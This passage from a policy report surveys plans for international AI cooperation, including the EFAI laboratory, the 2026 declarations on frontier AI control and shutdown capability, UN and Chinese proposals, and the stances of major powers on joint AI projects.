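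According to Le Fil IA, EFAI is supposed to be an open, non-profit laboratory that experiments with new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. It would therefore avoid competing directly with the American companies, as Juijn and colleagues recommended, and take the gamble on new ideas that Leicht thinks countries shouldn't depend on. At €160 million a year, the gamble is easy to defend, because the members would lose only a tiny share of their budgets if it failed. But they would need far more money to turn a successful idea into a frontier model, and nobody has promised that yet.

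#### Who would decide, and who would own the results

EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advisers do not usually control budgets or release models, and early press reports do not explain who will do so at EFAI, how the seven states will vote, or on what terms another country could join.

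The voting rules matter because so much of the money may be private. If "more than €1 billion" is the total, private partners are supplying up to 80% of it. CERN accepts donations but gets its regular budget from its member states, and Petropoulos and colleagues wanted companies to have no vote in their laboratory. Funders who provide most of the money will probably expect some influence over the research. That would matter less if the money came mainly from philanthropists, whom the planners of the 2026 version hoped to attract along with investors.

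Those planners also wanted partners from outside the EU, and CFG suggested Canada, Switzerland and Britain. None of the three is a founder of EFAI. Britain and Canada have two of the strongest research communities outside the United States and China, and EFAI is short of money and late to start, so it has good reason to invite them soon.

"Open" could mean that a laboratory publishes only its papers, or its code as well, or even the weights of every model it trains. Publishing everything would settle who has custody of the models. But the earlier plan was to hand off successful projects once "private capital can take over", and Hürriyet Daily News describes the seven-country collaboration as a way to foster new European start-ups. If both aims survive, companies would own the products built on publicly owned early research.

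European governments have given up control over jointly made weights before, when the models were too weak for it to matter much. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers from many countries used a French public supercomputer to train a language model called BLOOM and published its weights. The EU has since helped fund OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 organisations are building open models for European languages on a budget of about €37 million. EFAI will face a harder choice only if it succeeds. It could promise now to publish all its weights, but a government might want to break that promise the first time a model proved good at hacking.

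Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has responded to an appeal by 59 Europeans by inviting leading AI scientists and entrepreneurs to a summit in Warsaw in early 2027, as Money.pl's *Tusk zaprasza czołowych inżynierów* (2026) reports. The summit should take place shortly before EFAI opens, giving the founders a chance to settle some of the open questions.

### Two declarations on control

Many more governments have signed up to controlling frontier AI than to building it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The Dutch government released a version with 21 countries a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

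The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

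They do not mention joint development, and come closest to it when they ask that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The institution they have in mind resembles the inspectorate in Belfield's scheme and would have no model of its own. Hausenloy and colleagues would object that testing a model before release comes too late to stop a dangerous training run.

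Nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. In it, developers commit to having ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This resembles the kill switch in Miotti's plan for MAGIC, except that each company would control its own.

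The signatories agreed to hold only safety-testing material in common. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their safety tests in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which could include testing tools and methods. This cooperation is useful, takes little effort, and avoids the difficulties of sharing model weights, because a spy gains little from a published benchmark and the other countries lose nothing if one leaves.

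Support has also been uneven across the two declarations. Only Finland and the Netherlands signed both and helped found EFAI. Germany joined the September call but did not sign the November declaration in Paris. France stayed out in September but backed the November declaration, as did Britain and Japan.

### The United Nations and China

The UN has studied how countries might share AI but has not proposed building any. In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by the secretary-general published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a network of training centres and a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power and data. The body's members considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet. They thought governments might need an institution with powers of inspection and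 enforcement if the risks became more serious.

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. These bodies can inform governments but have no authority over AI developers. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call were therefore asking the UN to reconsider the step its advisers had put off two years earlier.

The advisers' proposed fund is more relevant to sharing. Its shared pool of computers would let researchers in poor countries adapt existing models or train small ones, much like the compute bank in some versions of MAGIC, but it would not give their governments any control over a frontier model.

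In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Shanghai that China wanted to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested basing it there. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and technical standards and to help developing countries adopt AI. They did not offer other governments a share in training a frontier model, or votes over the models of companies such as DeepSeek.

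For many countries this may still be a better offer than anything in the Western consortium plans. They would soon get help using AI, without paying for a laboratory. Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their models, though some have begun to withhold the weights of their best ones.

### Where the other large powers stand

| | September call | Paris Declaration | Main course |
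|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Private development and exports |
| China | No | No | National companies and its own international body |
| Britain | No | Yes | Testing, diplomacy and some national investment |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | National computing and cooperation with allies |
| Japan | No | Yes | Voluntary rules and national investment |
| India | No | No | National models and subsidised computing |

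(The September column shows who had signed by 22 September. The call remained open to others.)

The United States is the government most hostile to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. The United States prefers to sell AI to other countries, and an executive order of July 2025 promotes exports of complete American packages, from chips to finished applications. Allies that buy a package get a service and perhaps a data centre, but no vote on what the model may do.

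Britain has the most experience of testing frontier models, through its AI Security Institute. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to negotiate a global AI deal during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Such a deal would need the United States and China, so it is more likely to cover safety rules than joint ownership. Britain has also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies and research. Its 2025 action plan called for computing partnerships with like-minded countries, which would be a modest first step towards pooling resources.

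Of all governments, Canada's talks most like a future member of a middle-power consortium. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. Canada has committed about C$2 billion to domestic computing capacity, far less than the roughly $45 billion that Leicht's project would cost Canada.

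Japan has put more effort into rules than into joint development. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and imposes no penalties on companies.

India has focused on building its own capacity. In 2024 it approved a programme worth about $1.2 billion that gives researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips and supports Indian language models. BharatGen's part in Project Tapestry gives India some practical experience of joint training, which most governments discussing a consortium lack. But India gained this experience through a non-profit alliance, without signing an agreement with another state.

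### Support for MAGIC or an Intelsat-style project

No government is known to have endorsed MAGIC or MacAskill's Intelsat-style project. Parts of both plans have received some official support, but usually without the shared ownership that makes them consortia.

The nearest thing to MAGIC is the verification body that signatories of the September call want to explore, which could become the inspectorate that a worldwide limit on training would need. The signatories have not agreed to ban anything or to reserve dangerous research for one laboratory. Miotti's group ControlAI has had more success with legislators, and by December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Their statement did not include a joint laboratory either, and most of them were not in government.

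In Washington, supporters of a large public AI project have favoured a national one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. MacAskill hopes to prevent a US-only project of this kind. He would have to persuade its supporters that they need allies, and persuade others in Washington that the government should take over the work of private companies.

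Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, which MacAskill lists as founders of his proposed project, have joined Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains. The agreement could help the United States secure the chips and materials the project would need. But if allies commit those supplies through Pax Silica without asking for a vote on American models, they will give up much of their bargaining power.
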